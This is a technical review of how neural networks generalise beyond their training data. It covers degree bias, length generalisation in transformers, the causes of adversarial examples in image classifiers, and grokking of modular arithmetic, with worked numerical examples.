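| x₁ | x₂ | In training? | Correct answer, x₁x₂ | Lowest-degree fit, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | No | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | No | 1 | −1 |

A network that learns x₂ is wrong on the whole unseen half. More training data from the seen half would not help, because x₂ and the target function agree there.

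Abbe and colleagues proved that networks with fixed random hidden units are biased toward low-degree functions when there are many inputs. With d inputs, using a product of k of them requires squared weights of order d^k. Ignoring constants, the mixture (1 − a)x₂ + a·x₁x₂ requires squared weights of (1 − a)²d + a²d², which is smallest at a = 1/(d + 1), or about 0.06 for 15 inputs. The bias toward low degrees also depends on the activation function. It disappears if the hidden units square their inputs, because degree 1 then requires squared weights no smaller than degree 2 does.

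In the example above, copying the nearest training label would give the same wrong answers, since each unseen input differs from a training input only in x₁. Another of their experiments separates the two explanations. The rule was again x₁x₂, but training left out only the inputs where both entries are −1, for which the correct answer is 1. The nearest training inputs are all labeled −1, so copying or averaging their labels would give −1. The lowest-degree fit is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives −3. Transformers and networks with random hidden units learned functions very close to this fit, so their predictions fell well outside the range of the training labels.

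The preference for the lower-degree function was weaker in ordinary fully connected networks, which mixed in some of the higher-degree function, and large learning rates could weaken it further. It also weakened when there were few irrelevant inputs. A transformer almost recovered the product of four entries when the input contained only those four, even though one of them never varied in training. Adding a few irrelevant entries made it learn the lower-degree function again.

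### From short problems to long ones

Length generalisation means solving longer problems than those in the training data. Abbe and colleagues connect it to the preference for low degrees by using lists of 1s and −1s and treating the number of −1s as a list's length. If the rule multiplies all 15 entries and the training lists contain at most ten −1s, some function of degree 10 or less fits the training lists perfectly. By their theorem, this function's average squared error on longer lists is above 1,001², or about a million, although every correct answer is 1 or −1. In their experiments, fully connected networks learned less of the true product when the training lists were limited to fewer −1s.

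Transformers generalise to inputs longer than those they were trained on much better for some tasks than for others. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) points out that scaling laws may predict a model's loss but not its length generalisation. It also discusses a conjecture by Zhou and colleagues that transformers succeed on longer inputs exactly when the task has a short program in RASP-L, a programming language designed to resemble what transformers compute.

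Addition shows how the format of a problem can matter. According to *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), addition with the digits reversed has a short program of this kind, while ordinary addition is harder. To write 4,999 + 1 from left to right, a model must account for the carry from the last digit before it writes the first. In reverse order, each digit depends only on two input digits and the previous carry. The paper also cites work by Zhang and Parkes in which self-training, where a model learns from its own answers, extended ordinary addition from 6-digit examples to 24 digits. Self-training works partly by extending the range of the training data.

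Models failed clearly in some 2026 tests on sequences longer than those in training. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) tested modular arithmetic on sequences twice as long as any in training. In one set of results, with only the final answer supervised in training, accuracy never exceeded 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that reliable generalisation to much longer sequences remains hard, even with careful tuning of how the model represents position. Its Sudoku solver avoided the problem by summarising its reasoning as it went. The total reasoning became orders of magnitude longer than in training, but each segment stayed about the same length, which the paper describes as a much simpler form of generalisation.

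Longer training can make length generalisation worse. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), transformers trained with weight decay scored highest on RULER, a test of long inputs, after about 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without weight decay, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher, though the score later fell to almost half that peak. Dropout helped substantially. The paper's hypothesis is that the models overfit to the training length. Weight decay limits bending in small ReLU networks, but here it worsened extrapolation to longer inputs, so a bias that helps within the training range may not help outside it.

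*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) found the opposite effect of training time. On binary and decimal addition and multiplication, models trained longer had lower training loss and did better on longer numbers. Perhaps further training brings a model closer to an exact rule when its architecture suits the rule, and otherwise fits it more tightly to the training lengths. The two papers used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't settle whether this is right.

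The choice of training examples also matters. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, prove guarantees that depend on the number and length of the training strings. They find that lengthening the strings can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them, and their experiments support the theory. Similarly, in the x₁x₂ example, a network would learn more from a few inputs with x₁ = −1 than from any number with x₁ = 1.

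We can therefore often foresee a network's predictions outside its training range from its architecture and inductive bias. Whether those predictions are correct depends on how well the architecture and bias match the task, not only on distance from the data. For example, a ReLU network can continue a linear rule far beyond its examples, yet get x₁x₂ wrong after a change to a single entry.

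## Why can a tiny change to an input flip the answer?

Networks can also fail on inputs extremely close to their data. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a change too small for people to notice can make an image network give a completely different answer. Images altered in this way, called adversarial examples, directly test the prediction that small input changes cause small output changes.

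The direction of a change matters much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues measured size as the root mean square change over all the pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1. Two small networks that had fitted their MNIST training digits perfectly got every digit wrong after changes averaging about 0.06 that were chosen to cause errors. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only about 5% of digits. For AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, the chosen changes averaged 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

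Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the smoothness assumption behind many kernel methods does not hold for deep networks. Researchers had debated whether networks could generalise far from their training examples, but had assumed that they would generalise very close to them.

The changes also transferred between networks. About 20% of the examples made for one of the two small networks fooled the other, and some fooled networks trained on an entirely separate set of digit images, so the weak spots can't all be accidents of a single training run. Szegedy and colleagues described them as rare "pockets" in the input space, but *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) cites later evidence that they form dense regions.

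### Many small effects that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that even a linear function has adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. Suppose f(x) = w·x has 150,000 inputs, about as many as a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one input by 0.01 moves the output by 0.0001. If we change every input by 0.01 and choose the signs at random, most of the effects cancel, and the output typically moves by √150,000 × 0.0001, or about 0.04. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the effects add up to 150,000 × 0.0001 = 15.

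Both changes have the same length, about 3.9, so the slope is about 0.01 in a typical direction and 3.9 in the steepest one. Suppose two photographs from different classes differ by 0.3 in a typical pixel value, which puts them 116 apart. For the score to fall from 10 to −10 between them, the average slope needs to be only 0.17. The steepest slope is over 20 times the slope needed to fit the labels, even though the function has no curvature and is therefore perfectly smooth in one of the two senses from the first section. The difference between typical and steepest slopes also explains how a network can be nearly flat along typical paths near its training images and still have adversarial examples.

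Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that real networks are linear enough for the same thing to happen. They used a linear approximation of the loss around each MNIST image to calculate a change of 0.25 to every pixel, which leaves the digits readable. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, so the wrong label usually scored far above the correct one.

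*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear account. It reports that an image and its adversarial version usually lie on different linear pieces of the network, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. This refutes the assumption that the network is exactly linear around each image. But a path can cross many slight kinks and keep roughly the same slope, so the small effects could still add up. The linear account has a larger gap, because it shows that a steep direction is possible but doesn't explain why training produces one when the labels allow much gentler slopes.

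### Features that predict well but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the reason in the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still correlates after the worst small change to each image. A faint texture that appears in most pictures of frogs could be useful without being robust. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so a network will also learn ones that aren't robust.

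To test this, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new class for each training image and changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then trained a fresh network on the altered images, labelled with their new classes. The images looked unchanged to a person, so the labels looked wrong. The table gives the fresh network's accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10 and from a version of ImageNet with nine groups of animals.

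| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most striking because the visible content of every training image pointed to the wrong answer. On CIFAR-10, the network still gave the correct class for 43.7% of test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%. As a control, the team altered the images using a network trained to resist such changes. The fresh network then gave the correct class for 5.8% of test images and the shifted class for 65.5%, so the procedure alone does not produce the effect.

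The experiment is also evidence against the prediction that the training examples nearest in pixel values determine the answer. The alterations had a length of at most 0.5, while two CIFAR-10 images whose pixel values typically differ by 0.1 are 5.5 apart, so altering the images hardly affects which of them are closest to a test image. In the set where each class took the next one's label, every training picture of a cat was labeled "deer". A method that copied the labels of similar pictures would tend to call a new cat a deer, but the network more often called it a cat.

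Fragile features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since two networks that learn from similar data tend to find the same features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for another network.

However, some adversarial examples have a different source. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed examples that do not transfer between networks. A new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots specific to one set of weights.

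Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many respond to small parts of things people also recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether fragile features are as useful as ordinary ones, and argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

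### Boundaries that stay close to the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose a geometric explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. If photographs lie near a low-dimensional surface, training constrains the network only near that surface. In their account, training first pulls the decision boundary close to the whole surface, then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary so that each training image ends up on the correct side. A short step off the surface is then enough to cross the boundary. They observed both stages in small networks whose training points lay on a line in a plane or on a plane in three dimensions.

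This picture can also account for the relabelled images. Suppose cats and dogs both lie at height 0, and the boundary dips to −1 beneath the cats and rises to 1 above the dogs. Everything above the boundary is labelled "cat", and everything below it "dog". Altering a cat moves it down to −2, where it is labelled "dog", and altering a dog moves it up to 2, where it is labelled "cat". A new network trained on the altered images with these labels has to put its boundary above the altered cats and below the altered dogs. If the boundary again passes at −1 and 1, the new network labels unaltered cats and dogs at height 0 correctly.

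Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders to estimate the data surface near each real image. When they allowed only changes along that surface, flipping the answer took a change several times as large as when they allowed any change. Some of the changes along the surface also made visual sense, such as adding a circle at the top of a 7 to make a 9. If this holds generally, a network could interpolate smoothly along the data surface and be steep only in directions that leave it.

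The measurements do not establish this, because a gradient pointing in a random direction would give similar results. In n dimensions, such a gradient has only about √(k/n) of its length along a k-dimensional surface, so a change confined to the surface has to be about √(n/k) times as long as an unrestricted one to have the same effect.

| Data | Dimensions of surface and input | Measured increase in length | Expected for a random gradient |
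|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

The increase was larger than expected by chance only on CIFAR-10. The surfaces were also estimated only roughly, since the autoencoder's reconstructions on CIFAR-10 were an average of 7.88 away from the original images, about 26 times the length of a typical adversarial change. The geometric account is therefore well supported in two and three dimensions but much less so for photographs. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why adversarial examples transfer.

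### Robust fits that gradient descent does not find

Fragility can also come from gradient descent's bias toward certain functions among those that fit the data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved this in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on points nearly at right angles to one another.

Suppose there are 2,500 training inputs, each a list of 10,000 numbers with length 100, all at right angles to one another. Half have the label 1 and half −1. Any two inputs are 141 apart, so a function needs a slope of only 2/141, or 0.014, to fit the labels. Vardi and colleagues construct a robust network with one ReLU per example, each active only near its own example. No change shorter than 25 to a training input can flip this network's answer.

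A much simpler function also fits the data:

f(x) = Σ y_j (x_j · x) / 10,000.

At the training point x_i, every term is zero except its own, which equals y_i. Moving the input slightly from x_i in the direction of Σ y_j x_j raises all 2,500 terms a little, and moving it the opposite way lowers them. These changes add up, so a move of length 4 is enough to turn −1 into 1 or 1 into −1. The slope in that direction is 0.5, about 35 times the slope needed to fit the labels.

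The fragile function needs much smaller weights. Half the sum of squared weights is 1 for a two-ReLU network that represents it, and about 2,500 for the robust construction. When gradient flow fits the data under the usual classification losses, the weights tend, up to overall scale, towards values satisfying the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that separate the classes by a fixed margin. Vardi and colleagues proved that every network satisfying these conditions is fragile, however wide it is. With m training examples and d input dimensions, a single change of order √(d/m), added to some training points and subtracted from others, flips the answer at all of them.

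The opposite holds for points on a line, where the exact fit with the smallest weights is never steeper than the steepest segment between neighbouring points. When the input has many dimensions, small weights favour units that each help fit many examples, and a small change can then affect all of them together.

The theorem covers only changes to training points and requires fewer examples than input dimensions. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same change also flipped almost all the answers with much larger training sets. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes both restrictions for data that form well-separated clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. When gradient flow fits such data, the resulting network classifies new inputs accurately, but a small change to an input can flip its answer, even though robust networks exist.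 The proof still covers only networks with one hidden layer and data with a limited number of clusters.

These results are compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' explanation. In the example with 2,500 points, the weighted sum is a feature that predicts every training label, but a small change to the input can flip its prediction. The data allow both this feature and a robust alternative, and gradient descent learns the fragile one because it needs smaller weights.

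### Features that share directions

Some work from 2025 traces fragility to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, so changing one feature also slightly changes the readings of others. Suppose 400 features each overlap with the "cat" feature by 0.05, positively or negatively. If someone changes each of them by 0.05, with signs chosen to match the overlaps, the "cat" reading moves by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1. With random signs, it would typically move by about 0.05. Many small changes add up here as they do in the linear account, but they are changes to features instead of pixels.

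*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) compared an ordinary model with one trained to resist adversarial changes. Normal inputs activated few overlapping features in either model, but adversarial inputs activated many in the ordinary one. The average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary model. This fits the superposition explanation, but training for robustness changes many other things too, so the smaller overlap could be a side effect. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) develops the same idea with toy models and public data sets.

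### Training on the worst changes

The most direct way to make a network more robust is adversarial training, which adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data and recalculates the alterations as the network changes. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments, this reduced the error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%, because random noise rarely points in a direction in which the network's output changes steeply.

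Adversarial training also slightly reduced the error on ordinary MNIST digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. But on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The table gives the share of test images their networks classified correctly, both unaltered and after the most damaging changes the team could find within a given length.

| Training | Unaltered | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
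|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images with only robust features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

The bottom row uses training images that were each rebuilt to contain mainly the features used by the adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a partly robust network, so fragility depends on the data as well as the training method.

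These results are from 2019, so they show the size of the trade-off then, not what the best networks can do now. Still, the gain in robustness was large compared with the loss of 4.4 percentage points in ordinary accuracy. The same architecture can therefore learn a function that is much less steep in its worst directions, but ordinary training does not produce one.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy from adversarial training to the loss of useful features. Shamir and colleagues argue instead that deeper dimples make the boundary turn more sharply, so it misses some small groups of images. The drop may be avoidable. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but only adversarial training finds it.

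### How many weights does a smooth fit need?

Network size also limits how smooth an exact fit can be. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with p weights that fits n noisy examples with d inputs each must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

√(nd/p).

Fitting n labels takes about n weights. According to this law, fitting them while keeping the slope at a moderate constant takes about nd weights.

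The proof uses the fact that a function with limited slope is nearly constant over most high-dimensional data. Suppose the labels are 1 or −1 at random, and f is one fixed function whose slope never exceeds L. Its values mostly stay within about L/√d of their average, so at least one of the values 1 and −1 must be rare, with probability at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance that f fits all n examples is then at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p weights of limited size can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits is therefore at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

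The standard ImageNet training set has 1.28 million images, each with 150,528 numbers when reduced to 224 × 224 pixels. For a network with 25 million weights, the formula gives

√(1.28 million × 150,528 / 25 million) ≈ 88.

Here the labels lie between −1 and 1, and the inputs are scaled so that two typical examples are about 1 apart, so a slope of about 2 would be enough to go from −1 to 1 between them. But 88 is only a rough guide to scale, because including the constants from Bubeck and Sellke's proof would divide it by about 81, and by more if the labels contain little noise.

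The law also depends on several assumptions:

- The labels must contain noise, and the network must fit them more closely than the true rule does. Without noise, a small network might fit them with a gentle function. Stopping training before the network fits the noise also avoids the conclusion.
- The weights must not be extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke show that the law can fail without this limit, even for networks with three layers.
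- The inputs must come from a distribution on which functions with limited slopes stay close to their average (a property called isoperimetry), or from a mixture of such distributions. High-dimensional Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere both qualify.

The right value of d for photographs is also unclear. If photographs lie near a lower-dimensional surface, Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds with the surface's effective dimension in place of the number of pixel values. The slope for the ImageNet example would then fall from 88 to about 9 if the effective dimension were 1,500, and to about 1 if it were 20, which would hardly be a restriction.

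Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with robust accuracy in MNIST experiments from 2018, though they call the comparison highly speculative. Robust accuracy rose sharply from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached about 95% at 3 million. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million weights. That is closer to the measured range than the tens of thousands needed for an exact fit alone.

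For ImageNet, they suggested that good robust networks might need 10 to 100 billion weights, when the networks researchers were training for robustness had 100 million to 1 billion. But they based this estimate on 14 million images. With the standard 1.28 million, it falls to about a tenth, not far above the largest networks they mention.

Extra weights make a smooth fit possible but don't ensure that training finds one. In Frei and colleagues' setting, gradient flow produces a fragile network no matter how many weights it has. The law also applies only to a function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data with an extremely small average squared slope and still be very steep in a few places. So even when the law forces a steep slope somewhere, it doesn't prove that ordinary photographs have adversarial examples close to them, and the evidence for that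 comes from the experiments.

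## Can interpolation explain a network that learns an exact rule?

In most of the tasks so far, similar inputs usually had similar labels, so a network could do well by interpolating between its examples. In modular addition and parity, the examples closest to an input have a different label from it. Networks can still learn both tasks exactly.

### Tasks where the neighbours are wrong

Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 = 37. Researchers usually encode each number as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in that number's position and 0s elsewhere (one-hot encoding). A pair (a, b) is then a list of 226 entries with two 1s. Nothing in this encoding indicates that 50 is closer to 51 than to 90.

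Two pairs are √2 apart if they share one number in the same position and 2 apart if they share neither. Each pair therefore has 224 nearest neighbours, 112 with the same first number and 112 with the same second. Changing one number always changes the sum, so none of the 224 has the right answer. If they all vote, each of the 112 wrong sums gets two votes.

The examples with the right answer are as far away as possible. Of the 12,544 pairs that share neither number with (a, b), 112 have the correct sum and 111 have each wrong sum. Even a weighted vote over every other entry in the table therefore picks a wrong sum, unless distant pairs count more than twice as much as near ones. Every missing pair also lies outside the convex hull of the others.

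A network that learns this rule contradicts the prediction that nearby examples determine the answer, but it need not be steep. If the answers are one-hot lists too, different answers are also √2 apart, so a slope of 1 is enough.

In parity, the label is 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s, so an input's nearest neighbours also give the wrong label. The input 1011 has label 1, but its four nearest neighbours, 0011, 1111, 1001 and 1010, all have label 0. Most research uses sparse parity, in which only k of the n input bits affect the label and the network has to learn which ones.

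With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible rules. Each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones, so 20 examples are usually enough to identify the right rule. Copying the nearest example's label works much worse. Even with a million random examples, the nearest one typically differs from a new input in eight or nine places, and its label is right only about 63% of the time.

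### The late jump in accuracy

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network fitted the training half almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of data. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, when training used 25–30% of the table, each percentage point removed increased the number of steps needed by 40–50%. Some rules were too hard to learn within the steps allowed. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised its examples, even with 95% of the table.

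A late jump does not by itself show that a model has found a rule, so finding out what a network has learned requires looking inside it. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression and Gaussian processes. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on tasks like modular addition.

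### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used weight decay and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs, with all the training pairs in every step. The network soon fitted the training pairs, and its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 steps.

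The network's first layer, the embedding, turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. Nanda and colleagues found that this layer places the 113 symbols around circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113 then means adding their angles, because subtracting 113 changes the angle by a whole number of turns and leaves the point on the circle unchanged.

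The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of each angle. The middle layers combine them using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. For each possible answer c, the last layer uses the results to compute cos(w(a + b − c)) and adds up the values for the five frequencies. The correct answer gets 1 at every frequency. The table shows three of the scores for 100 + 50, giving each frequency the same weight (the trained network weighted them somewhat differently).

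| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

At frequency 14, the answer 45 scores almost as well as 37, because eight steps around that circle make nearly a full turn. The other frequencies distinguish the two answers.

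A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also tested the explanation by deleting parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines to the last layer, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers. This is unusually complete evidence of how a network works, although this network can add only these 113 symbols.

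The same method showed when the rule appeared. Until about step 1,400, the network fitted its training pairs without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 steps, its training loss stayed low, but removing the frequencies damaged the fit more and more. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the rule, although the test loss hardly changed. The test loss dropped between about steps 9,400 and 14,000, when, according to Nanda and colleagues, weight decay removed the remaining memorised answers.

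Their networks did not generalise without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay, but it used random batches, whose noise may have had a similar effect.

### Why a fixed kernel struggles

The voting argument does not rule out kernel machines, because they can assign negative weights to examples. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved a limit that does apply to kernel machines, provided the kernel stays fixed and treats all symbols alike.

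An untrained network has no built-in distinction between symbols, so it would learn just as well if we swapped the symbols for 5 and 90 throughout the data. The same is true of a kernel machine that uses the untrained network's tangent kernel. On average, such a machine must do equally well on the real addition table and on any version with the rows, columns and answers shuffled. With n examples, it can only combine n fixed functions, which are too few to approximate so many different tables well.

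Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that these machines need a fixed fraction of all p² pairs, however large the modulus p is. With fewer, their expected squared error is at least half that of a model that always outputs zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, networks that learn features can succeed with about p^(5/3) pairs, which is 10% of all pairs when p is about 1,000 and 1% when p is about a million.

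The smaller number applies to networks with one hidden layer of squaring units that separate the right answer from the others by a wide margin without any very large weights. Mohamadi and colleagues rely on experiments to show that gradient descent finds such networks. The lower limit for kernels is on squared error, and a model with a large squared error could still rank the right answer first. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar limit holds for accuracy.

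Results on parity are similar. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so features that suit one rule don't help with another. A model whose features are fixed before the relevant bits are known therefore needs enough features for every possible rule. That means 19,600 features when three of 50 bits are relevant, and about 10 billion when ten are. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), the required model size grows at least as fast as n^k, where n is the total number of bits and k is the number of relevant ones.

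Networks that learn features can avoid this growth. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) describes Daniely and Malach's proof that gradient descent can train a moderate-sized network to learn sparse parity, although no kernel method of moderate size can learn it well. Their proof uses a specially designed mixture of inputs. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion with a more general theory of feature learning.

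A smaller network may still need a lot of data. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) cites a 2022 result in which the required width depends only on k, the number of relevant inputs, but the network needs about n^k examples, where n is the total number of inputs. With three relevant inputs out of 50, that is roughly 125,000 examples, although 20 would usually be enough to identify the rule.

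### The interpolator's reply

Someone who believes that networks interpolate can accept all these results and reply that the results measure distance in the wrong space. Once a network has placed the numbers on a circle, addition is a smooth function, because turning either number by a small angle turns the answer by the same angle.

Suppose the pair (100, 50) is missing from the training data. On the circle with frequency 14, the closest numbers to 50 are 42 and 58. The known sums 100 + 42 = 29 and 100 + 58 = 45 lie on either side of the correct answer, 37. Copying either label would be wrong, but the point halfway between them on the circle is exactly 37, so smooth interpolation in this space gives the correct answer.

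Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, provide the best support for this reply. They showed that kernel machines can also grok modular arithmetic if they repeatedly re-weight their inputs. Their method, the recursive feature machine, repeats three steps:

1. Fit the training data exactly with a kernel machine f, using a kernel such as (xᵀMx')², where the matrix M sets how much each combination of inputs counts.
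2. Average ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the training examples. This measures which directions in the input change the output most.
3. Replace M with the square root of that average.

Mallinar and colleagues used a modulus of 61. The training loss was zero in every round, but accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose quickly to 100%. The method uses no neural network and no gradient descent on weights.

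By the end, the entry of M linking a first number to a second depended only on their sum or their difference, modulo 61. This pattern emerged gradually during the rounds in which test accuracy hardly changed. When the researchers transformed the inputs with a random matrix that had the same kind of pattern, an ordinary kernel machine solved the task without re-weighting. Neural networks given the transformed inputs and trained on 17.5% of the table reached 100% accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, whereas networks with ordinary one-hot inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

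The last step of the computation is therefore interpolation, but interpolation does not explain why the method succeeds. The first and last rounds use the same training data and kernel formula, and both fit the data exactly. Only M differs, yet test accuracy rises from near zero to 100%. The explanation must lie in how the method learns M, the representation. Mallinar and colleagues know of no simple preference, such as one for smoothness, that would lead a learner to modular arithmetic.

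Calling the final model a kernel machine is also a weak claim if its kernel can depend on the data. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that any learned function Ψ is then a kernel machine with kernel Ψ(x)Ψ(x'). A single training example x₁ with coefficient 1/Ψ(x₁) reproduces Ψ everywhere, as long as Ψ(x₁) isn't zero.

Modular multiplication shows how unfamiliar a learned space can be. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

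| Power of 3 | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To multiply 2 by 4 modulo 7, we can write them as powers of 3, 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, and add the exponents. The result is 3⁶ = 1, which agrees with 8 modulo 7. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into addition on a circle where 2 sits between 3 = 3¹ and 6 = 3³.

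Mallinar and colleagues saw no pattern in their matrices for multiplication until they reordered the numbers by discrete logarithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports the same structure in a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. Earlier analyses had used the waves that suit addition and concluded that the network's method was less interpretable. The network does interpolate between neighbours in this ordering, but the learned-space objection applies again because nobody could say which numbers are neighbours without knowing some number theory.

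The two groups agree that the model generalises because its features change, but they disagree about why the jump in accuracy comes late. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a network's tangent kernel barely changed until the network had fitted the training data, and then changed drastically. They attribute the delay to a late switch from the kernel regime to feature learning. Mallinar and colleagues saw no such switch in their kernel machines, and most of their measures of feature learning in networks began to improve early. So a late switch can't be the general explanation, though it may still describe some networks.

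### Does training search for programs?

Some researchers draw a much broader conclusion from the addition network. They propose that deep learning works like program synthesis, the search for a program that reproduces given data. They use "program" to mean a computation built from simple pieces that each use only a few inputs. On this view, networks predict well on new inputs because gradient descent tends to find short programs.

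Besides the addition network, proponents cite image networks in which researchers have traced a car detector back to simpler detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. They also argue that networks of practical size can learn functions of many inputs, possibly because those functions are built from simpler parts. The student networks described earlier fit this idea well, since they learned a sum of three functions faster than expected from the dimension of their data.

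Proponents concede that the evidence shows that networks can learn such programs but not that they usually do, and that cases as clear as the addition network are rare. They also concede that nobody has precisely defined what counts as a program in a network whose weights vary continuously, and that it is unclear how gradient descent, which uses only the local slope of the loss, could search such a large space of possible programs.

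They reply that clear cases may be lacking because current tools can't read the programs, much as someone measuring single transistors in a games console would struggle to work out the game. That may be right, but the hypothesis then has the same weakness as interpolation in a learned space. Hardly any result could refute it unless someone specifies in advance what would count as a program.

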